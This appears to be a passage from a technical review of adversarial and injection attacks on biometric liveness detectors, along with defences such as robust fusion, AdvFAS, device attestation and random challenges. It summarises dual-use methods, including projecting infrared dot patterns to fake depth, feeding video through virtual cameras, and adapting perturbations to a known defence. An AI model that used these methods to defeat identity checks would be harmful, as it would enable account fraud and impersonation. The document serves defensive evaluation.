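| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 25% |

The bound shows when the attacked stream cannot outvote the others. In the remaining cases, an attacker may still fail, because they would have to find an input, or build an object, that the image network turns into the right embedding. The bound also assumes that the other streams are independent of the attacked one. If the software estimates depth and infrared from the colour image, an attacker who controls that image can influence all three votes.

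### Experiments on networks attacked through one input

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured how often one perturbed stream overrides two clean ones. The study tested one network that recognised actions in kitchen videos, one that found cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street scenes, and one that judged whether film reviewers sounded positive or negative. None was a biometric detector. Each used three streams, and the attacker knew the whole model but could alter only one stream.

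The table gives the results for cars. Average precision runs from 0 to 100, and missed cars and false alarms both lower it. The street-scene network received a colour image and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner (lidar) and one computed from the images of two cameras.

| Fusion | No attack | Colour attacked | Laser depth attacked | Camera depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined embeddings | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
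| Mean of the streams | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive weights, trained on perturbed data | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Robust fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Only the two clean streams | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

A network given only the two clean streams scored above 90 in each case, so those streams contained enough evidence for a correct answer. The ordinary fused networks also received those two streams but failed because of the third.

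The film review experiment is closer to attack detection in one respect, because its network also chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With joined embeddings, the network's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% when the attacker perturbed the sound, 51.2% for the video and 39.5% for the text, where the attack replaced one word per sentence. Perturbations calculated on a network with a single stream also worked against fused networks, so the attacker didn't need to know how the fusion worked or what the other streams contained.

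Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, reached a more favourable result, again with street scenes. They compared networks that used a camera, a lidar or both. Without an attack, the mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.322 for the camera, 0.238 for the lidar, 0.350 for a network that combined features from both sensors late and 0.361 for one that stacked the two inputs at the start. When the team perturbed one input, the fused networks generally remained more accurate than a network that had only that input. Stacking was clearly more robust than late fusion against perturbations of the whole image, but the two hardly differed under the other attacks.

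Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that in their two harder tasks, fusion gave no significant advantage over a single stream under the same attack. The strength of the attacks may explain part of this, because Wang and colleagues' strongest image attacks left every model inaccurate. A fused network can be more robust than a single-sensor one and still fail badly, which matters to an operator and is compatible with both studies.

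Wang and colleagues also found that strengthening one stream can weaken another. They used adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data. When only the camera images were perturbed, the stacked network's precision on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and the network became more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar and even to most of the camera attacks. Training against attacks on both inputs reduced these problems but improved robustness only slightly. A developer who hardens the colour stream of a face detector should therefore test its depth stream again.

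### Robust fusion and the stream that disagrees

The robust fusion in the table learns to leave out the stream that doesn't fit the others. For $k$ streams, a small network compares their embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$, written $o_i$, estimate how likely it is that stream $i$ is the perturbed one, and the last estimates how likely it is that all are clean. The model also contains $k+1$ small fusion networks. Network $h_i$ ignores stream $i$, and $h_{k+1}$ uses every stream. The result is their weighted sum:

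$$e_{fused} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, h_i(e_1, \ldots, e_k)$$

If the small network calculates a 0.9 probability that the depth stream is perturbed, the fusion that ignores depth receives 90% of the weight. During training, the program repeatedly calculates new perturbations against the current version of the model. It leaves the large networks that process each stream unchanged, so it trains only about 3.3% of the parameters in the street-scene task.

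The attacker in the tests knew about this defence and calculated the perturbations against it. Robust fusion still came within about five points of the network that received only clean streams. Without an attack, its precision for cars fell by about three points, which Yang and colleagues don't regard as a notable loss. The method worked less well on the kitchen videos, where the small network identified the attacked stream in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 94% to 98% in the street scenes. Yang and colleagues think this is because sound and motion share less information than two depth maps of the same street.

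A face detector can't safely adopt the method as it stands. In the earlier silicone mask example, the thermal stream disagrees with the others but is the only correct one, so excluding it would let the mask through. The trained network might not exclude the thermal stream, because it learned to find calculated perturbations rather than masks, but nobody appears to have tested this.

A detector has the simpler option of rejecting a presentation when its streams disagree, without working out which one is wrong. CTNet, which compares the transitions between streams, treats disagreement as evidence of an attack. But sunlight on a depth camera also makes the streams disagree, so a phone might need to ask for another attempt or a PIN.

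There seem to be no published tests of calculated single-stream attacks on fused face or fingerprint detectors. The closest evidence comes from work on the depth and infrared cameras that face systems use.

### Giving a photograph a false shape

A structured-light camera calculates distance from how far its projected infrared dots shift, but it can't distinguish its own dots from another projector's. In the earlier example, a flat photograph at 400 mm shifted every dot by 75 pixels. If an attacker's projector places the dots around the eyes at a shift of 70 pixels, the camera calculates a distance of about 430 mm there and produces the depth map of a face from a flat photograph.

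Wu, Cheng and colleagues, in *DepthFake* (2023), used this weakness against three commercial liveness products. They estimated the victim's facial relief from one photograph and projected a matching pattern onto a print. For systems that also checked colour, they perturbed the print with the help of the scores that the colour detector returned. The figures are shares of camera frames that passed:

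| Liveness software | Depth check only | Colour and depth checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| Average | 79.4% | 57.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 59.4% for the last figure, but 57.4% is the number in its results section and fits the three products' results.

The second stream reduced the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to distortion from aligning the projected pattern with the print, which is an example of the conflict between sensors. But more than half of the frames still passed. Every attack that passed the liveness check also passed the identity check, which used only the colour image.

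These percentages don't translate directly into successful break-ins, because the team recorded 1,000 frames per person, and successive frames of the same print under the same projector are far from independent. A test on a commercial access-control device is more informative. The device rejected an ordinary photograph, but with the projected pattern, 61.16% of the frames passed. These included runs of at least six in a row, so requiring a few consecutive passing frames would not stop this attack.

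The attacker also has to set up equipment in front of the device, so a staffed border gate is much less exposed than an unattended door. The attack also requires a camera of the same model for preparation and, to defeat the colour check, access to that check's scores. Wu and colleagues propose that cameras change their dot pattern at random, so that an attacker would have to read each new pattern and respond in time. They did not test systems that combine depth with an ordinary infrared image.

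Other work supports the finding that a colour photograph contains enough information to forge a plausible depth map. *Demonstrating the vulnerability of RGB-D based face recognition to GAN-generated depth-map injection* generates the map with a neural network and simulates an attacker who sends it and the photograph straight to the system, so it tests the detector but not the camera. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* uses structured light in the physical world and accounts for head movements and skin reflectance, but it targets the identity decision.

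### Infrared images and Windows Hello

Windows Hello lets people sign in to a Windows computer with their face. In 2021 Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk found that its camera supplied both colour and infrared frames, but the software used only the infrared ones. According to the news report *Windows 10 security*, the colour frames could contain anything, and an attack succeeded with colour frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob.

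Tsarfati connected a device that imitated a camera and supplied an infrared image of the computer's owner. The attack shows that a second stream adds no protection when the software doesn't use it. Because this was an injection attack, it doesn't show that an object can pass as a real face in front of an infrared camera. The Record (2021) reports that Windows would normally have rejected a static image but did not apply this restriction to the infrared input.

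According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), an attacker needed possession of the computer, an enrolled user, custom hardware and an infrared image of that user. CyberArk's demonstration used a real infrared image. ID Tech Wire suggested that an ordinary photograph from the internet would be enough, which conflicts with Microsoft's list. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) rated exploitation as "less likely" and recorded no known cases.

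On 13 July 2021, Microsoft released updates that restrict Windows Hello to trusted cameras. Existing users had to confirm their identity once with their PIN, and users could also choose to block all external cameras. Enhanced Sign-in Security, which relies on special hardware and firmware, already protected computers that had it turned on. According to CyberArk, the attack remained possible in some scenarios after the updates (Threatpost, 2021).

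The update addressed the more serious weakness, the fake camera. Comparing the colour and infrared frames would have exposed the cartoon, but an attacker who can supply both streams could have used a photograph of the owner instead.

### Changes that only an infrared camera records

An attacker can also alter what a genuine infrared camera records. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) used face patches that are invisible to people but look dark in near-infrared light. A search program chose the patches' shapes and positions using only the recognition model's predictions and probabilities. It also simulated how skin reflects the light, so that the patches would work on real faces. In physical tests, the attack had an average success rate of 82.46% across several models, compared with 64.18% for the best earlier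 method.

The study attacked face recognition, not presentation attack detection. The person wearing the patches is alive, so a detector that accepted them as alive would be correct. The 82.46% doesn't measure success at making a mask look like skin in infrared. The study shows that an attacker can change the infrared image while leaving the colour image almost untouched. The experiments on fused networks assume this kind of control over one stream.

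Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, show that an attacker can use near-infrared light to make a model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, as well as an arbitrary one. They projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs and reached success rates of up to 100% against cameras without an infrared filter. They expect the method to work against face recognition too, but they tested it only on signs.

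### Physical attacks on every stream at once

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews patches and clothing that hide a person from visible and thermal cameras at the same time, including clothing whose wearer can switch the effect on with heat. But these attacks only have to stop a surveillance system from finding a person. An impostor at a face scanner has to look alive to every sensor and also match a particular victim, so far fewer objects would work. The paper also suggests treating disagreement between the visible and thermal images as a warning sign.

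For face systems, there is evidence that an attack can deceive colour and depth sensors together. Wu and colleagues did this with a print and a projector, and a realistic mask can do it because it copies both the colour and the shape of a face. No published experiment seems to have tested a complete biometric system with a single object designed to deceive colour, depth and thermal or short-wave infrared sensors at once. The lack of reported successes is therefore weak evidence that systems combining these sensors are safe.

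A convincing test would give the attacker time to adapt the object to all the sensors, since a real attacker would have that time. It would also test the same object without the calculated changes, and count only presentations that the system matched to the victim. Until someone runs such a test, a bank or border agency can reasonably expect a thermal or short-wave infrared camera to make an attack harder, but has no measurement of how much harder.

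## Protecting the model and the path from sensor to model

Without adding sensors, developers can also train the model to withstand changes calculated to fool it, and check that the images it receives really come from the camera. Neither defence replaces the other, because a model trained this way may still accept an unaltered video of the victim that an attacker has fed into the software, and checking the source of the images doesn't stop the camera from recording such changes when they are printed on a mask.

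### Training on perturbed images

In adversarial training, the program takes each image $x_k$ with its correct label $y_k$ and searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. It then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(s_w(x_k+\delta),\, y_k\big)$$

In this min-max problem, the attacker picks the worst change within the limit $\varepsilon$ and the developer picks the weights. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so programs approximate it with a few gradient steps. Each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so with ten steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as long. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes adversarial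 training as the most popular defence, despite the longer training time.

It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Take the earlier detector that sums 10,000 pixels with weights of ±0.01, where changing every pixel by 0.01 raises $z$ by 1.0. Suppose the detector can use either of two cues:

| Cue | Strength per pixel | $z$ for an attack | $z$ after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed dots | 0.005 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
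| Flat shading | 0.05 | −5 | −4 |

The perturbation overwhelms the dots but not the shading, so adversarial training makes the network rely more on the shading. In the earlier invented example, however, the dots were the more accurate cue on ordinary images. The network would therefore become harder to deceive deliberately but make more mistakes on those images.

Chen and colleagues measured this drawback on WMCA in *AdvFAS*, which also attacked three published face detectors. Each cell in the table gives the share of ordinary images classified correctly, then the share of perturbed attacks detected. An iterative gradient method generated the perturbations.

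| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | 91.10%, 22.15% | 25.43%, 99.87% | 87.32%, 92.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.58%, 5.59% | 22.25%, 100% | 90.26%, 98.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90%, 20.33% | 25.07%, 94.69% | 88.55%, 97.80% |
| Cross-modal focal loss | 86.57%, 2.11% | 21.83%, 99.89% | 86.10%, 95.90% |

The results in the middle column are too poor to be explained by the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training. About 79% of the recordings in WMCA are attacks. If the test images had a similar mix, DepthNet must have accepted at least two thirds of the ordinary attacks to be wrong on 75% of the images. An attacker would succeed more often against this network with an unaltered image than with an adversarially altered one.

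A network that had solved the min-max problem wouldn't behave like this, because the perturbation limit also allows an image to be left unchanged. The training may have taught the network to recognise perturbations instead of attacks. Other adversarially trained versions classified exactly 79.27% of ordinary images correctly, about what a detector would score by labelling everything an attack, and none did better than that on WMCA. Chen and colleagues explain that the decision boundary shifted away from ordinary images. Whatever the cause, adversarial training is a weak baseline for AdvFAS in this table.

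### AdvFAS and its corrector

AdvFAS leaves the detector's own task largely unchanged and adds a second output, the corrector, which shares most of the network's layers. The detector outputs a liveness score $f(x)$ and the corrector a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The final score is their product:

$$ES(x) = f(x)\, g(x)$$

If a perturbed mask gets $f = 0.95$, the corrector should output a value near 0, which brings the product below the threshold of 0.5. For a real face with the same $f$, it should output 1, which leaves the score unchanged.

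During training, the program perturbs only attack images. It uses the perturbed images to train the corrector but excludes them from the detector's loss, so that they don't distort its classification of ordinary images. When the detector is already right, the corrector learns not to change the score.

Because $g$ can't exceed 1, the product can lower a score but never raise it. If the detector gives a real user 0.4, the corrector would have to output 2.5 to bring the score to 1. Chen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the corrector can also fix such rejections, which their formula doesn't allow.

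AdvFAS greatly improved detection of perturbed attacks with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On DepthNet, the share of these attacks that passed fell from 78% to 8%. Results were weaker against patch attacks, which put a conspicuous pattern on part of the face. DepthNet's detection rate for patch attacks rose from 3.90% to 74.78%, and ResNet-18's rose from 10.26% to 90.04%.

Chen and colleagues also tested physical objects. When they put printed, perturbed glasses on a mask, AdvFAS detected 88.48% of the images, compared with 20.37% for the undefended network. But when the objects were designed to deceive a face recognition network instead of the detector, AdvFAS detected 78.09% of the images, compared with 93.21% for the undefended network. The images are frames from short videos of volunteers, so they are not independent trials.

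A bank would also want to know how many customers AdvFAS rejects. The accuracy on ordinary images combines rejected users and accepted attacks in one figure, so it doesn't show this.

### The Adversarial Liveness Detector

Galli, Gravina and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial liveness detector*, used perturbed fingerprints mainly to help a detector generalise. They reasoned that a perturbation exploits minor details of a print, so training on perturbed prints should direct the network to the important parts. Casula, Galli and colleagues (2023), in *Fingerprint Presentation Attacks*, describe the training:

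1. A network pretrained on everyday photographs learns to separate ordinary real prints from casts.
2. A gradient method calculates perturbed versions of both real and fake prints against this network. The network then trains further on the originals and the perturbed versions, all with their original labels.
3. Training continues on the same images, but without the usual random changes in brightness and saturation.

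Before the defence, at least 99% of the perturbed prints deceived the network. Casula and colleagues report no such figure for the finished detector. The procedure they describe calculates the perturbations only once, whereas full adversarial training recalculates them as the weights change. An attacker could therefore calculate new perturbations against the finished network, and the published results don't show how well it would resist them.

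The evidence for the detector comes from the 2021 fingerprint competition. Galli and colleagues report placing first out of 23 participants, and the LivDet results page lists their group first in Challenge 1. But Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, count 23 algorithms across two challenges, only ten of them in Challenge 1. Galli's best version, ALD_C, classified 92.75% of comparisons correctly with its complete system, averaged over four test sets. That was the best result without additional training data, which two Dermalog entries used to reach 94.08% and 96.27%.

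That ranking includes matching. On detection alone, another entry without additional data, JLWLivDetD, accepted fewer casts in three of the four sets:

| Test set | APCER, ALD_C | APCER, JLWLivDetD |
|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, consensual | 31.82% | 8.16% |
| Dermalog, consensual | 4.74% | 2.84% |
| Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | 83.28% | 54.44% |
| Dermalog, ScreenSpoof | 60.09% | about 99% |

(The competition paper gives 40.24% for the last figure, but the accuracy and BPCER in the same row imply about 99%.) The training didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar casts, since ALD_C accepted most of the ScreenSpoof casts. None of the competition's casts contained a calculated perturbation, so the ranking doesn't measure robustness to such perturbations. It also doesn't show how the same network would have done if it had been trained without the perturbed prints.

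### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence with perturbations calculated as if it didn't exist. A defence that works only while it is secret gives little protection against an attacker who has studied the system, because they can include the defence in their calculation. Against AdvFAS, for example, they would look for a change that raises the product $f(x)\,g(x)$ instead of $f(x)$ alone.

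Chen and colleagues ran such a test, with four attacks that targeted the detector and the corrector together. They report that accuracy stayed at 70% or more, but this is an average of the accuracy on ordinary images and on perturbed ones. If DepthNet still classified 87% of ordinary images correctly, an average of 70% would mean that it detected only 53% of perturbed attacks, compared with 92% before the attacker adapted. AdvFAS would still be much better than no defence. It also has a mathematical guarantee, but this may not hold against an adaptive attacker, because it assumes that the corrector's error on each input is limited, and such an attacker searches for inputs where the error is large.

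Defences that clean the image before the detector sees it need the same test. In 2023, Hong, Kang and colleagues, in *Adversarial2Adversarial*, trained a network to remove perturbations from fingerprints without giving it clean examples. The network receives one perturbed copy of an image, $\hat{x}$, and tries to reproduce another, $\hat{y}$. Since it can't predict the noise in the second copy, it achieves the lowest squared error by producing the average of the possibilities:

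$$D(\hat{x}) = \text{average of } \hat{y} \text{ given } \hat{x}$$

If the noise averages to zero, this is the best estimate of the clean image. But a program calculates a perturbation from the image to push the score in one direction, rather than at random, so different perturbations of the same image may share a pattern that doesn't average out.

The team tested the method on 1,000 real prints and 1,500 casts from one scanner:

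| Images | Correct without denoising | Correct with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 93.16% | Not reported |
| Perturbed, one gradient step | 60.00% | 79.79% |
| Perturbed, iterative method | 0.00% | 64.99% |

Casts make up exactly 60% of the test images, so the 60.00% accuracy under the one-step attack may mean that the network called every perturbed image a fake. If so, the attack got no casts through. With two older denoising methods, accuracy was about 40%, the share of real prints, so the network may have accepted every cast. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors were rejected real prints or accepted casts.

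Hong and colleagues call the test attacks "untrained", but these attacks used the same two methods as those in training, with a larger limit on the change. The attacker also ignored the denoiser. An attacker who knew about it could calculate a change that still works after denoising by maximising $s(D(x+\delta))$ instead of $s(x+\delta)$.

Robust fusion kept most of its accuracy against an attacker who knew about the defense, but that test did not use a biometric detector. The 2025 fingerprint competition used perturbations calculated without knowledge of the entries. After seeing the results, Orrù and colleagues advised developers who build on widely used open-source models to consider adversarial training. Testing that advice would require calculating new perturbations against each retrained detector.

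### Injected video

A perturbation is easiest to use when the attacker controls the exact pixels that reach the detector, as in an injection attack. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes this attack on remote identity checks, where customers use their own devices. The attacker installs a virtual camera, a program that the device treats as a camera but that supplies whatever frames the attacker chooses. These can be prepared pictures or videos of the victim, or live video from a real camera in which software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's, frame by frame.

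Injection avoids most of what weakens a physical attack. The injected image doesn't pass through a printer, screen or lens, so a fine pattern can survive unless the software resizes or compresses the video. Injection also scales better than a mask, which works for one victim in one place, because a program can run the same procedure for thousands of accounts without anyone making an object.

An unaltered photograph may be enough to fool a detector that looks only for physical attacks. A perturbation becomes useful when the service also checks for signs of face swapping or image generation.

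### Checks between the camera and the server

Device attestation gives a server some evidence about the software running on a device. The server sends a random number, and the device signs it together with a statement about its software, using a secret key kept in protected hardware. The server checks the signature. An attacker can't reuse an old signed statement because each session uses a different number.

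Attesting the device doesn't show that every frame came from its camera. A camera with its own key could sign a fingerprint, or hash, of each frame along with the server's number. Changing one pixel would change the hash and invalidate the signature. Microsoft's restriction of Windows Hello to trusted cameras addressed the same weakness. Such protection is harder to require of customers with old laptops and cheap webcams. The camera could also sign a frame of a photograph held in front of it, so the service still needs presentation attack detection.

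When the hardware can't authenticate the camera, a service can examine the session. It might compare the camera's reported name and resolutions with those of known models, or check whether frames arrive at the intervals a physical camera would produce. An attacker who controls the device can imitate these signals once they know which ones the service checks.

False alarms limit how strictly a service can treat flagged sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an injection, and a check catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of genuine sessions. In a million sessions, it would flag 990 attacks and 9,990 genuine sessions, so only 9% of the flagged sessions would be attacks. Some genuine customers may be flagged because they use virtual camera software to blur their background in video calls. Asking flagged customers for further proof would make more sense than closing their accounts.

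A random challenge tests whether the video responds to something the attacker couldn't have known in advance. The screen can flash a random sequence of colours while the server looks for matching reflections on the face, or the app can ask the user to turn their head in a random direction. With four colours and six flashes, a prepared video would match by chance with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{4096}$$

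This assumes that the server can read every colour correctly, which is harder in a bright room or with a dim screen. It also does little against live face swapping, because the attacker sits in front of a real camera and can turn their head when asked, and the software may carry over the coloured light from their face to the fake one. Face swapping adds a delay, but so does an ordinary internet connection, so a short delay is weak evidence of an attack.

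### One model for physical and digital attacks

The remaining check examines the image itself for signs of a physical object or digital manipulation. Because a remote service doesn't know which it will face, researchers have begun training one model to detect both. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) introduced the largest dataset for this purpose, UniAttackData+. The dataset includes every type of attack for each of its 2,875 people, so a model can't use a person's identity as a clue.

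Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniAttackData+*, report on a challenge that used this dataset. It contains 18,250 videos of real faces and 679,097 fakes, produced by 14 physical and 40 digital types of attack. The digital ones include face swaps, generated faces and 16 methods of adversarial perturbation. Under the challenge's protocol, teams trained mostly on simple attacks and then faced more advanced ones in the test. They set their thresholds at the equal error rate on development data. Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final:

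| Team | ACER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facevengers | 0.144% | 99.71% |
| TeleAI | 0.178% | 99.64% |
| AKLab | 0.53% | 99.97% |
| bklzhn | 2.10% | 98.93% |
| CMSR | 4.62% | 96.01% |
| FaceGuardians | 8.11% | 90.14% |
| Tohoku Aoki Lab | 11.07% | 90.47% |
| Five other teams | 25.22–32.81% | 61.22–92.35% |

The winning system is a detector built on CLIP, an image and language model, and trained on pairs of original and reconstructed images. A variational autoencoder produces each reconstruction, which looks almost the same as the original but has the fine texture of a generated image. The detector learns to recognize that texture from the pairs. To preserve CLIP's existing abilities, the team kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights.

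The best scores are less certain than they look. AKLab compared all the test images with 13 known real faces and labelled the 100 nearest as real. If that was its final answer, its ACER and accuracy imply that the test contained only about 95 to 101 real faces. The winner's figures are consistent with rejecting none of them, but with so few, the rule of three means its true rate of rejecting real faces (BPCER) could be about 3%. AKLab's method also wouldn't work at a border gate, which has to judge each traveller on arrival and can't group them with thousands of later travellers.

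Ma and colleagues also list an equal error rate of 6.22% for the winner, which can't describe the same test scores. With an ACER of 0.144%, neither error rate can exceed 0.288% at the chosen threshold, and moving the threshold until the two are equal could only lower the larger one. The 6.22% may come from the development data, but that would make the near-perfect test result harder to explain. Finally, the perturbed videos existed before the challenge began, so no attacker adapted to any of the entries.

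Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, show how much depends on having seen similar attacks. Their detector, MoAE-CR, adds several small networks called experts to CLIP's image network. Each expert $k$ receives its own weighted average of the image's patch embeddings $x_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_k = \sum_i a_{ik}\, x_i$$

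The weights $a_{ik}$ depend on both the patch and the expert, so one expert may specialise in printed dots and another in the edges of a swapped face. The full design also splits the features into parts that the experts process separately. Two additional losses pull embeddings towards the centre of their own class, real or fake, and push the two centres apart.

The team tested MoAE-CR on the original UniAttackData, which covers 1,800 people and has two physical and twelve digital types of attack. When training included all the types, its ACER was 0.37%, compared with 0.79% for CLIP without the additions. A harder protocol left physical attacks out of training in one test and digital attacks in another. The average ACER rose to 15.13%, with a standard deviation of 12.10 points. Since there were only two results, one of them must have been about 24% or higher. MoAE-CR improved on the best earlier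 method, which averaged 22.42%, but a bank couldn't rely on it to recognise a new kind of forgery.

### What a certificate covers

Buyers can't run all these tests, so they often look for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers injection attacks, but its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, is unfinished. The FIDO Alliance sets requirements for certifying biometric components. NIST SP 800-63-4, the US government's digital identity guidelines, covers the wider service, including how it enrols people and signs them in.

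Adversarial perturbations can be used in both presentation and injection attacks. A perturbed mask held up to the camera fits the ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack, so a laboratory could test it as another species of attack instrument. The same perturbation added to a video file belongs in an injection test. A certificate is evidence of resistance to either attack only if the test report lists that attack. The report should also state whether the tester knew the detector or could query it.

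When a vendor advertises a certified test with no errors, the result covers only the attack instruments and the version that the laboratory tested. The vendor may have retrained the model since then.

### Attempt limits, a second factor and hidden scores

Since any detector can fail, the system around it has to limit what an attacker gains from a failure. The simplest way is to cap the number of attempts, because repeated attempts can turn a modest chance of success into a near certainty. After a few failures, the phone or bank can require a PIN or a human check. Honest users with a persistent problem, such as unusual glasses, will also reach the cap and need a fallback that isn't easier to attack than the face check.

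A limit on attempts per account doesn't stop an attacker who moves from one account to the next. If each injected video has a 0.1% chance of success and each account allows three independent attempts, an attacker who tries 10,000 accounts can expect about 30 successes. A service therefore also needs to count attempts by device and network, and to look for similar videos across accounts.

A second factor, such as a key stored on the customer's phone, makes attacks at this scale much harder because the attacker also has to obtain something from each victim. The benefit depends on the factors being separate. If a face check on the phone unlocks the key, a thief who deceives that check gets both factors.

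Services should also keep the liveness score hidden, because both the query attack on CDCN and the DepthFake attack on colour checks relied on returned scores. If the user sees only "accepted" or "try again", an attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. For the same reason, a rejection message shouldn't reveal whether the detector or the comparator caused the rejection.

Hiding scores slows this kind of search but doesn't stop it. Cao and colleagues' attacks on face systems needed only the final decision, but they took repeated queries, so hiding scores works best combined with a cap on attempts. Neither measure prevents an attacker from preparing a perturbation on a surrogate model, which requires no contact with the real system until the first attempt.
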